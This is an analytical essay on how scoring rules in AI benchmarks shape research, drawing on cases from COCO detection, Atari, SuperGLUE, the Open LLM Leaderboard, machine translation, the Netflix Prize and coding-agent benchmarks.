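From Fast R-CNN to RetinaNet, the score at an overlap threshold of 0.5 rose by about half, while the score at 0.75 more than doubled, so boxes did become tighter. But RetinaNet's main new idea was a way to stop easy background regions from dominating training, which has little to do with placing box edges precisely. Deeper networks also helped at every threshold. In the 2015 COCO contest, the entry by Zagoruyko and colleagues came second to one built on ResNet, a much deeper general-purpose network.

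Detection had also improved quickly under the old rule. The best score in ImageNet's detection contest, which used a threshold of 0.5 for all but small objects, rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues reported that training the 2013 winner's method on the larger 2014 training set raised its score only to 26.3%, while the same team's improved method reached 32.0% on that set. Better methods thus mattered more than additional data, and researchers developed them without the prompt of a stricter threshold.

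COCO also changed the images at the same time as the scoring rule. About 40% of its objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and many are partly hidden. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, credits COCO's "harder scenes and stricter metrics" with speeding up work on precise detection, but either change alone could have had that effect. A later contest on the Open Images dataset kept the 0.5 threshold, according to *Weighted boxes fusion* (2019), but it is a poor comparison because researchers could enter the same detectors in both contests, so a method developed for COCO would have spread to Open Images anyway.

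### The case against the stricter rule

Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi objected to COCO's average in their 2018 report on YOLOv3, a detector built for speed. At IoU 0.5, YOLOv3 came close to RetinaNet and took about a quarter of the time per image. It also beat DSSD513 by 4.6 points at that threshold but scored slightly lower on the COCO average.

They complained that COCO's creators had never justified the new rule. Rewarding tighter boxes makes labeling the object correctly count for less, although people notice a wrong label much more readily than a slightly misplaced box. They also cited a finding that people struggle to distinguish an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. That is weak evidence against COCO's rule, because all its thresholds are 0.5 or higher and a machine that uses the box, such as a robot gripper, may need more precision than a person looking at it.

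Redmon and Farhadi have a better argument, which is that the human-drawn boxes used for scoring are themselves inaccurate. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that ImageNet's annotators were off by an average of about five pixels in each direction. If a program draws a perfect box around a 100-pixel object and the annotator's box is five pixels too large on every side, the IoU is 0.83. The program then fails at the 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 thresholds because of the annotator's error. Redmon and Farhadi acknowledged that COCO's boxes were probably more accurate, because its annotators traced the outlines of objects. They also admitted that they were partly looking for a way to make a middling result look good.

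The rule stayed in use despite their objection. *Efficient Graph-Friendly COCO Metric Computation for Train-Time Model Evaluation* (2022) describes COCO's metrics as still dominant in object detection. But *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) notes that results for YOLOv5, a later detector in the same family, commonly include both the score at the old threshold and the new average. Users who only need to know roughly where an object is can therefore still choose a detector by the older measure.

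## Averages over many tests, from Atari to language models

COCO's average combines ten measurements of the same boxes. Benchmarks of general ability average results on tasks that have far less in common, such as steering a skier and shooting down spaceships. The maintainers of these benchmarks have to put the results on one scale and decide how much each should count.

In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. It became a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible.

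### Five games and four averages

A point in one game may be worth much more than a point in another, so researchers usually convert points to a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random player) / (human − random player).

Here are invented scores for two agents on five games, with four ways of combining them. Random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
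| Game 1 | 2,000 | 150 |
| Game 2 | 120 | 100 |
| Game 3 | 110 | 130 |
| Game 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Game 5 | 0 | 80 |
| **Mean** | **447** | 104 |
| **Median** (the middle score) | **110** | 100 |
| **Interquartile mean** | 78 | **103** |
| **Capped mean** | 61 | **88** |

The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With five scores, this roughly means dropping the highest and the lowest. The capped mean counts any score above 100 as 100.

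Agent A has the higher mean because of one game, and the higher median because the median doesn't reflect how badly A does on its two worst games. Suppose its developers could either raise game 1 from 2,000 to 3,000 or raise game 4 from 5 to 100. The first would add 200 points to the mean and the second only 19. Neither would change the median. Only the improvement on game 4 would raise A's interquartile mean, and it would put A ahead of B. But the interquartile mean can also miss a large change, since B's would stay the same if its score on game 4 fell from 60 to 0.

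### From the median to the interquartile mean

Because one game can greatly inflate the mean, researchers often reported the median instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how reliable the median was. They used Atari 100k, a version of the benchmark with 26 games and only two to three hours of practice on each. Most papers had trained each agent three or five times. Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known methods 100 times each and found that a reliable median would take about 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups could manage. With the interquartile mean, researchers could detect the same improvement in far fewer runs.

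Results also depended on which score from a training run was reported. The paper introducing a method called CURL had reported the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. CURL had appeared to improve on an older method, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL.

On the full set of games, the ranking of methods depended on the metric. Recent methods scored higher by the median and interquartile mean, but seemed to do worse on the games where agents were still below human level. Incentive theory would predict this if researchers were working towards averages that give little weight to the worst games, but better general methods may also have happened to suit the easier ones.

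Some researchers have since adopted the interquartile mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses it as its main metric. The switch makes lucky results less likely to be mistaken for progress, but methods designed in response to it are harder to find.

### An agent built for the worst games

By early 2020 the best agents beat the human benchmark on 51 or 52 of the 57 standard Atari games, but they often learned nothing on the others. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57. The table compares Agent57 with two earlier agents, also from DeepMind.

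| | Agent57 | MuZero | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766 | **5,662** | 4,622 |
| Median | 1,933 | **2,382** | 1,936 |
| Capped mean | **100** | 89.9 | 94.3 |
| Games above the human benchmark | **57** | 51 | 52 |

MuZero's score of 27,469 on Beam Rider added about 480 points to its mean. Perfect play on Skiing would score only about 108, so going from random to perfect play would raise an agent's mean by less than two points. Skiing is also very hard to learn because the game adds up the penalties for missed gates only at the end of the run. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion for Skiing.

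Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing, which differ in how much they seek out new situations and how far ahead they look. A controller learns which of them suits each game. The team also tried a similar controller on R2D2, without any reward for novelty. That version's mean of 5,462 was well above Agent57's, so developers who cared only about the mean would have had good reason to stop at that version. But it fell short of the human benchmark on three games.

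Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues thought it natural to concentrate on the games where progress had been slowest, so they used the capped mean, which emphasises games below the human benchmark. Agent57 paired a different metric with a different design, but the new metric didn't redirect the research, because the team chose it to fit a goal they already had.

### Sticky actions and the dispute over Go-Explore

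The original Atari console had no source of randomness. The same moves always led to the same result, so an agent could do well by memorising a good sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

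Many researchers tried to prevent memorisation by making the agent wait for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it started playing. The game was still just as predictable after the wait, and programs like the Brute still did well. Machado and colleagues instead proposed "sticky actions", where the game has a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action and ignoring the new one.

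On the game Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's score from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a popular method based on a neural network, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123, so DQN now outscored the Brute. DQN and another learning method kept most of their points on all five games in the experiment. The new rule gave developers of such methods little reason to change their approach.

It mattered more for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent may need hundreds of correct moves before it scores. In November 2018 a team at Uber announced that it had solved the game with a method called Go-Explore. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) explain in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that the method saves promising positions, reloads them and explores from there with random moves. This works because the simulator can restore a saved game exactly.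 A neural network then learns to imitate the best sequences despite random waits at the start.

Many readers objected that the Uber team hadn't used sticky actions. The previous record, an average of 11,347 points, came from a method trained and tested with them. The team replied that it hadn't known of a shift away from random waits, and tested its networks again. The table gives the average scores with and without programmed knowledge of what to track in the game, such as rooms and keys.

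| Test condition | Without game knowledge | With game knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random waits (26 November) | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Sticky actions, same networks (3 December) | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Sticky actions, retrained networks (12 December) | 33,836 | 281,264 |

Go-Explore still beat the old record by a wide margin, but the team had not shown that the algorithm could learn while the game was unpredictable. Lehman and colleagues argued that this often doesn't matter, since engineers can train a robot in a predictable simulator as long as the finished robot copes with the real world. They suggested one benchmark with randomness only in testing and another with randomness in training too. The distinction is sensible, but Machado and colleagues had proposed sticky actions for both training and testing. Other researchers were already following that proposal, including in *Contingency-Aware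 Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which reported 11,618 points on the same game.

The retraining, which took about two weeks, was clearly a direct response to the objections. Their longer-term effect is less clear. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) added a version of Go-Explore that handles randomness throughout training, but the team had already stated this plan in its original announcement.

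Some later work did address the weakness that sticky actions expose. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes a method for exploring unpredictable environments. With curiosity as the only reward, the method explored most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, while its predecessor made no progress. But researchers also had other reasons to work on unpredictability, since it is a problem in most real settings.

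Adoption of sticky actions depended partly on software. *Dopamine* (2018), a reinforcement learning research package, turned them on by default. But researchers could still choose their own conditions, and Ecoffet and colleagues complained that DeepMind had tested Agent57 in easier, mostly predictable games. Before Go-Explore, agents had scored points on Pitfall, another hard game, only without sticky actions.

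### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language researchers had a similar problem with combining scores. GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, averaged nine tests of English, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early systems scored about 64. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 and Google's BERT reached 80.2. By July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the human score of 87.1.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, introduced a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. They weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. Since the tasks varied in size, individual questions counted very unequally. A task on what pronouns refer to had 146 test questions, while a set of yes/no questions had 3,245, so one correct answer on the pronoun task added as much to the average as about 22 on the yes/no task.

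Wang and colleagues expected progress on SuperGLUE to require substantial new ideas, such as ways to learn from few examples. Their best baseline scored 71.5, against 89.8 for people. Less than two years later, in January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score, with 90.3. VentureBeat reported that a Google model had passed it too. DeBERTa represented word positions in a new way, but it was also very large for its time, with 1.5 billion parameters. Developers were already improving GLUE scores with larger models and more data before SuperGLUE existed, so the new average may have measured that approach more than it changed it.

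### A bias test outside the average

SuperGLUE also included Winogender, a test of gender bias that did not count towards the average. The system reads pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and must identify whom the pronoun refers to. The gender parity score is the share of pairs for which the system gives the same answer to both sentences.

A system can get perfect parity on Winogender by giving the same answer to every question. BERT scored 97.8% on parity but 51.7% on accuracy, little better than guessing. Adding Winogender to SuperGLUE's average would have been a mistake, because SuperGLUE averaged the metrics when a task had more than one. A system that always gave the same answer would have earned 75 points on Winogender, more than BERT's overall score of 69.

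Researchers did use Winogender, but it had a much smaller role than SuperGLUE's eight scored tasks. The papers on Google's T5 and on DeBERTa listed results for those tasks and left out Winogender. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported Winogender results in a discussion of bias, separately from its SuperGLUE scores. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that larger models had both higher accuracy and higher parity on Winogender. On a different test, however, larger models were more sensitive to gender bias. Winogender scores could therefore have improved because models got larger, without anyone working on bias.

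No version of SuperGLUE counted Winogender in the average, so it is impossible to tell how much more attention the test would have received if one had. Publication alone had seemed to be enough for the face analysis audit, but that audit presented the differences between groups as its main finding, while SuperGLUE's ranking did not take them into account.

### TruthfulQA on the Open LLM Leaderboard

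Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, opened its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to rank models that anyone could download. The leaderboard's average score included a safety-related test called TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common false beliefs, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The leaderboard gave each model a list of true and false answers and measured how much probability the model assigned to the true ones. Once the leaderboard had six tests, a six-point gain on TruthfulQA raised a model's average by one point.

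Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that some developers' training sets included TruthfulQA. This could happen by accident, because UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, included questions from the test. Other groups later released versions without them. A developer who used the original could raise the headline score without knowing why, and without making the model more truthful on other questions.

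The test also had a weakness that training could exploit. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer about 80% of the time on the test's single-answer version without seeing the question. The leaderboard used a different version, so this doesn't show that its top models had learned such rules, but a higher score was still weak evidence of greater truthfulness.

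In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests in its ranking. The new ones covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and none directly tested truthfulness. Developers who had worked on TruthfulQA to improve their ranking no longer had that reason to, but Hugging Face didn't track whether such work declined.

### Random guessing scores zero

The 2024 revision also changed how the leaderboard combined its tests. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on a four-choice test and close to zero on a test where it has to write the answer. Hugging Face therefore rescaled each score:

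new score = 100 × (old score − score from guessing) / (100 − score from guessing).

A result of 29% on a four-choice test becomes 100 × 4/75, or about 5.

Rescaling scores so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100 can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 0% on a written test and 52% on a two-choice test, while model B gets 10% and 40%. A has the higher plain average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52% becomes 4, and B's 40% becomes 0 because it is below chance. B now has the higher average, 5 to 2.

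Rescaling also changes how much each test counts toward the average. An extra percentage point of raw accuracy adds 2 points to the rescaled score on a two-choice test, 1.33 on a four-choice test and 1 on a written test, so developers have somewhat more reason to work on tests with few choices.

Like plain accuracy, rescaling gives models no reason to abstain. A penalty of a third of a point per error on a four-choice test would also give random guessing a score of zero. A model with 29 right answers and 71 wrong ones would score about 5 under either rule. But if it abstained on those 71 questions, it would score 29 with the penalty and still about 5 with rescaling.

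Hugging Face compared the old top ten with the new one and found five models whose positions had stayed relatively stable. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.0 points, ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.7. Some models with high scores on the old mathematics test scored almost nothing on the new one. Others did well on the new test after scoring zero on the old one only because the scoring software stopped reading at a colon. It's impossible to tell from the new ranking how much the rescaling mattered, because the tests, the software and the averaging all changed together.

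### Rule changes that followed progress

Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025. Its maintainers thought that the tests were becoming outdated and that keeping the ranking open might encourage developers to pursue the wrong goals. They had some reason to think that scores steered developers, because several models near the top of the old ranking came from more than 20 rounds of merging and further training, and many of the models it tested had few users.

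The usual averages for Atari, SuperGLUE and the Open LLM Leaderboard all let developers make up for a failure on one test with gains on another. Researchers tended to change these averages after better systems had made the old scores less informative. Larger language models were already being developed when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE and when Hugging Face replaced its tests, so the new rules may not have caused the gains that followed. Hugging Face kept an archive of the old results but stopped ranking new models by the old average.

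## What counts of papers, interviews and histories show

Hugging Face didn't track what developers worked on after it changed its leaderboard. For whole fields, published papers provide a rough record of what researchers worked on, because authors normally state which tests and metrics they used. Several teams have counted these choices in hundreds or thousands of papers, and others have asked researchers and funders for their reasons.

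### Ten years of translation papers

For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino searched the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for translation papers from 2010 to 2020. They read the 769 that compared at least two systems and recorded each paper's method of judging translation quality.

BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a reference, appeared in 98.8% of the papers, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human judges. That share rose to 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same period, researchers proposed 108 new metrics that agreed better with human judges than BLEU did, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at the same conferences other than the one that introduced them.

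Better metrics alone therefore did little to change how researchers judged their work. Marie and colleagues suspect that many authors kept using BLEU to compare their scores with earlier ones. Reviewers sometimes asked for it. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric, METEOR, without BLEU.

Many of the comparisons were unsound anyway. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores from earlier papers, a practice that had been rare before 2015. But BLEU scores depend on how a program treats details such as capital letters and how it splits text into words. When Marie and colleagues processed one Chinese-to-English system's translations in several common ways, the score ranged from 36.6 to 39.5. Authors who copied scores could be comparing results from different scoring rules without knowing it.

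The count covers research papers, not WMT's official rankings, which relied on human judges. It also ends in 2020, the year COMET appeared, so it can't show how much learned metrics have replaced BLEU since then.

### A few datasets account for most of the research

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied machine learning more broadly, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and results. For 133 tasks, they measured how evenly 26,691 papers were spread over 2,063 datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

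G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Here xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 if they use only one. Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. If researchers use five datasets 68, 8, 8, 8 and 8 times, the corrected value is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020.

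After adjustment for each task's size and age, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The change was smaller for language tasks, and whether it was a rise or a fall depended on the statistical model. Researchers were still making new datasets. In the median task, they had created 62.5% of the datasets for that task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of use. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

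Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same catalogue to follow 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks with longer records, they plotted how the best result on each metric changed over time and sorted the 1,079 curves by shape. The best result rose fairly steadily in 460 curves, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and barely moved before a sudden jump in 241.

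Results on a benchmark can level off because methods have stalled or researchers have lost interest, not only because the benchmark is saturated. Ott and colleagues also compared results with the best one reported so far, which could be well below a perfect score.

These counts suggest that a maintainer can't expect to redirect a field just by publishing another benchmark, since about half attract very little sustained use. They reveal much less about scoring rules. When researchers switched from top-5 error to top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, they kept the same dataset, so the switch wouldn't affect Koch and colleagues' figures. A count of papers using COCO also can't separate the effect of its new pictures from that of its stricter rule for boxes. Ott and colleagues did track metrics separately, but a curve for a new metric doesn't show whether anyone changed their methods.

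### What papers measure and what users need

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examines 200 papers sampled from ACL, the computer vision conference CVPR and the medical imaging conference MICCAI, 195 of which evaluated a machine learning system. The table shows how many papers followed each practice.

| | ACL (97 papers) | CVPR (73) | MICCAI (25) | All (195) |
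|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on data like the training data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
| Tested on different data | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Reported statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Reported error bars or similar | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Error bars were much more common in the medical imaging papers than in the general vision papers, although the medical sample was small and came from a single year. Researchers using similar methods may therefore follow different standards of evidence, perhaps because their reviewers expect different things.

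The most common metrics were accuracy, in 76 papers, and the F-score and closely related measures of overlap, in 74. The usual F-score is twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. A system with 80 correct detections scores 160/180, or 0.89, whether it has 15 false alarms and 5 misses or 5 false alarms and 15 misses. NIST's speaker recognition tests, by contrast, gave the two kinds of error very different weights.

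Hutchinson and colleagues describe six assumptions behind using accuracy on a test set to judge whether a system is fit for use. Two of them are that the test items resemble the cases the system will meet and that all errors are equally serious. Missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road is more dangerous than missing one on the pavement, but a driver-assistance program loses the same number of points for either mistake. Hutchinson and colleagues worked out what users need to know by argument and didn't survey people who deploy such systems, so they show that papers omit relevant information but not how often users miss it.

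The sample also contained no fairness analyses. The Gender Shades audit probably worked because it put public pressure on firms with products to sell, while researchers publishing papers mainly had to satisfy reviewers.

A more recent study, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), examined the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release models. It found that many are presented as general tests of knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. It argues that companies use these benchmarks more to position their products than to evaluate them scientifically.

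### How benchmarking prepared the ground for deep learning

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) tried to explain how one method came to dominate the field. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST staff who had introduced formal testing. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches to AI.

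Their account of benchmarking begins with DARPA's 1987 speech test, in which BBN's statistical system narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's, which relied on hand-written rules. Five more teams took part the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively, settling a dispute that had gone on for years. According to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, linguists had derided such methods as "dumb engineering".

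For the next two decades, several families of methods flourished at the same time. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to reviewers and theorists who valued other qualities besides accuracy. Many papers included learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that needed few examples got credit for it. Researchers later replaced most of these curves with tables of accuracy alone. This removed a reward for using data efficiently, although no benchmark maintainer had required the change.

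Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level, so those approaches' share of a fast-growing field shrank. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that scaling up was safer than trying a new idea. Adding data and computing power might bring smaller and smaller improvements in benchmark scores, the scientist said, "but at least you are guaranteed" to get them.

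The publication counts can't separate the effect of benchmark scores from the effects of faster chips, larger datasets and company money, which Koch and Peterson also credit. A later version of their history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning in turn made researchers more reliant on benchmark scores, because the systems were so hard to interpret that it was difficult to judge them by anything else.

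DARPA's air travel tests, NIST's speaker recognition tests and the first ImageNet contests all treated some failures as worse than others, so Koch and Peterson's claim that benchmarking rewarded accuracy alone is too simple for the early tests. But DARPA and ImageNet's organisers later dropped these distinctions, moving towards the narrower kind of rule that Koch and Peterson describe.

### The Netflix Prize

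In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) trace shared datasets to Bell Labs around 1960. W. H. Highleyman and a colleague collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people, and Highleyman later offered to mail copies to anyone who asked. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy scored only 19.6% on this set. Highleyman called the data an incomplete and temporary standard, but other researchers used it because it was available and let them compare results.

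In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It released 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers and set aside three million for testing. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, in about 40,000 teams.

The metric was the root mean squared error, which depends only on how far predicted ratings are from actual ones. Combining many different predictors usually reduces this error, and the scoring rule did not penalize complexity. The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% mark on 26 June 2009 and later won with a combination of 104 algorithms.

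Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, said the system's extra accuracy didn't seem worth the work of deploying it. Netflix had also launched streaming in 2007, so it could see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished. Predicting what would keep them watching had become more useful than predicting how many stars they would give. Netflix did adopt two algorithms from the team that led the contest after its first year.

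Orr and Kang see the Netflix Prize as a leaderboard that defined success too narrowly. The contest shows that a score and a large reward can attract enormous effort, and that competitors will neglect drawbacks the score doesn't measure. It doesn't show how they would have responded to a different rule, because Netflix kept the same target throughout. Netflix could drop its metric as soon as its business changed, but no single body could make translation researchers stop using BLEU.

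### Ideas that low scores may have pushed aside

Benchmarks may also discourage work on ideas whose value isn't yet clear. In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. They argue that an idea can become useful in this way only if someone keeps working on it, and that benchmarks make this harder when early results are poor.

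One example is the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, but it attracted little attention for years while many researchers turned to support vector machines. It later powered widely used voice assistants. Neural translation also existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many more years. New approaches had to compete with methods that already had years of tuning, software and computing infrastructure.

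The obvious weakness of these examples is that all the ideas eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe innovations researchers never pursued. They compare this to conservation, where biologists protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that AI research has narrowed in theme, but accept that computing costs and industry's growing role contributed.

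The histories don't fully support their reading of the LSTM's slow start either. Koch and Peterson say that neural networks fell out of favour largely because they were difficult to train, and that researchers also liked the mathematical guarantees of support vector machines, so low scores were only part of the problem. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning and says that it took striking benchmark results to start changing minds. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without benchmarks.

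Both accounts can be right. A benchmark can help an unpopular idea once the idea works well, but it gives researchers little reason to support the idea before then. The harm may often be a delay, as with work on ambiguous words in translation.

### What researchers say about their choices

Interviews can reveal why people chose a project, which paper counts can't, but people who agree to take part may have stronger views than those who don't. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers, and Koch and Peterson's study included 45 people. Both groups were mostly looking back over long periods, not describing their plans before and after a particular rule change.

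Recent interviews have similar limits. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop AI safety benchmarks, acknowledges that it had few participants, partly because people in industry were hard to recruit. This matters because companies now have so much influence over the field. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use language model rankings, asked interviewees to describe a specific occasion when a score had directly influenced a research decision. Such an example is better evidence than a general complaint about competition, though it still relies on memory.

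Knowing that a score is flawed doesn't seem to be enough to make researchers abandon it. Oh points out that a more rigorous method for comparing systems has existed since at least 2006, but that authors who make cautious claims find it harder to publish. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that researchers who refuse to compete on benchmarks risk their careers, and that colleagues may not recognise their work as a contribution.

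The case records suggest that researchers sometimes have more freedom than this. Unisys kept abstaining in DARPA's 1993 test although it gained nothing by doing so, and the Agent57 team prioritized the hardest Atari games over a higher mean score. Both groups were well funded, however, and a doctoral student who needs a conference paper may have much less freedom.

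## Experiments that change the rule and hold the systems fixed

In an experiment, researchers can change only the scoring rule, which they can't do with interviews or counts of papers. In some experiments, they re-score answers that systems have already given. In others, they tell a language model the rule and collect new answers, or train the model with the rule as its reward.

### Two rules for faster code

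The GSO and SWE-fficiency benchmarks test how well coding agents can make real software run faster. Both compare the agent's change with a reference, an existing change known to speed up the same program. GSO counts a task as a success if the agent's version is correct and at least as fast as the reference, and gives no credit otherwise. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference's, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios (the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio).

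Under the harmonic mean, a single bad failure can lower the score sharply. Suppose an agent matches the reference on 497 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks but fails on one where the reference made the program 1,000 times faster. A failed change counts as no speedup, so the agent's ratio to the reference on that task is 0.001, which adds 1,000 to the sum of reciprocals. The score falls from 1 to 498/1,497, or 0.33. Under GSO's rule, the same results would score 99.8%.

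In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took eight submissions that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards and swapped the scoring rules without rerunning the agents. The official rankings had a correlation of 0.452, where 1 would mean the same order, and disagreed on 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions. Scoring the SWE-fficiency outputs by GSO's rule raised the correlation to 0.762 and reduced the disagreements to 6 pairs. Scoring the GSO outputs by SWE-fficiency's rule lowered the correlation to 0.238 and increased the disagreements to 11 pairs.

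A shared rule therefore brought the two benchmarks closer in one case and pushed them apart in the other. The harmonic mean depends heavily on an agent's few worst tasks, which may have little in common from one benchmark to the next. On SWE-fficiency, the ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each submission's score. Chen and colleagues also tried raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no failure could count more than twice as much as a task that matched the reference.

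| Model behind the agent | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank, official | SWE-fficiency rank, minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With the higher minimum, SWE-fficiency's order matches GSO's except that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap places. Eight submissions are too few for the exact correlations to be reliable, but the two rules clearly reward different work. Under SWE-fficiency's official rule, a developer gains most by finding and fixing the few worst failures. Under GSO's, an agent that gets 95% of the reference speed-up earns nothing, so turning near misses into passes is probably the easiest way to gain points.

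### Leaving tasks out of the average

Dropping a task from an average gives it a weight of zero. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the SuperGLUE averages of more than 55 language models using different selections of the benchmark's eight tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 differed from one another in the order of the top three.

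Most of the models never came first, so the choice of tasks mattered mainly among those already near the top. Many models differed only in technical details, so some of the changes in ranking may have been between models that were practically equal.

The same paper has a stronger example from image recognition, a comparison of 32 models on a benchmark with three groups of tasks: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and tests of how objects are arranged in a scene. A different model scored highest in each group, so a researcher who wanted to build on the best model would start from a different one depending on which group counted.

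### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers had reported that language models acquire some abilities abruptly as they get larger. For example, small models almost always fail at adding four-digit numbers, but a larger one can do it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the metric often creates the jump. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability p⁵.

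| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily, while the middle one stays low and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave arithmetic problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The share of fully correct answers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of errors per answer in the same outputs fell smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had listed as sudden on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics that gave an answer either full credit or none.

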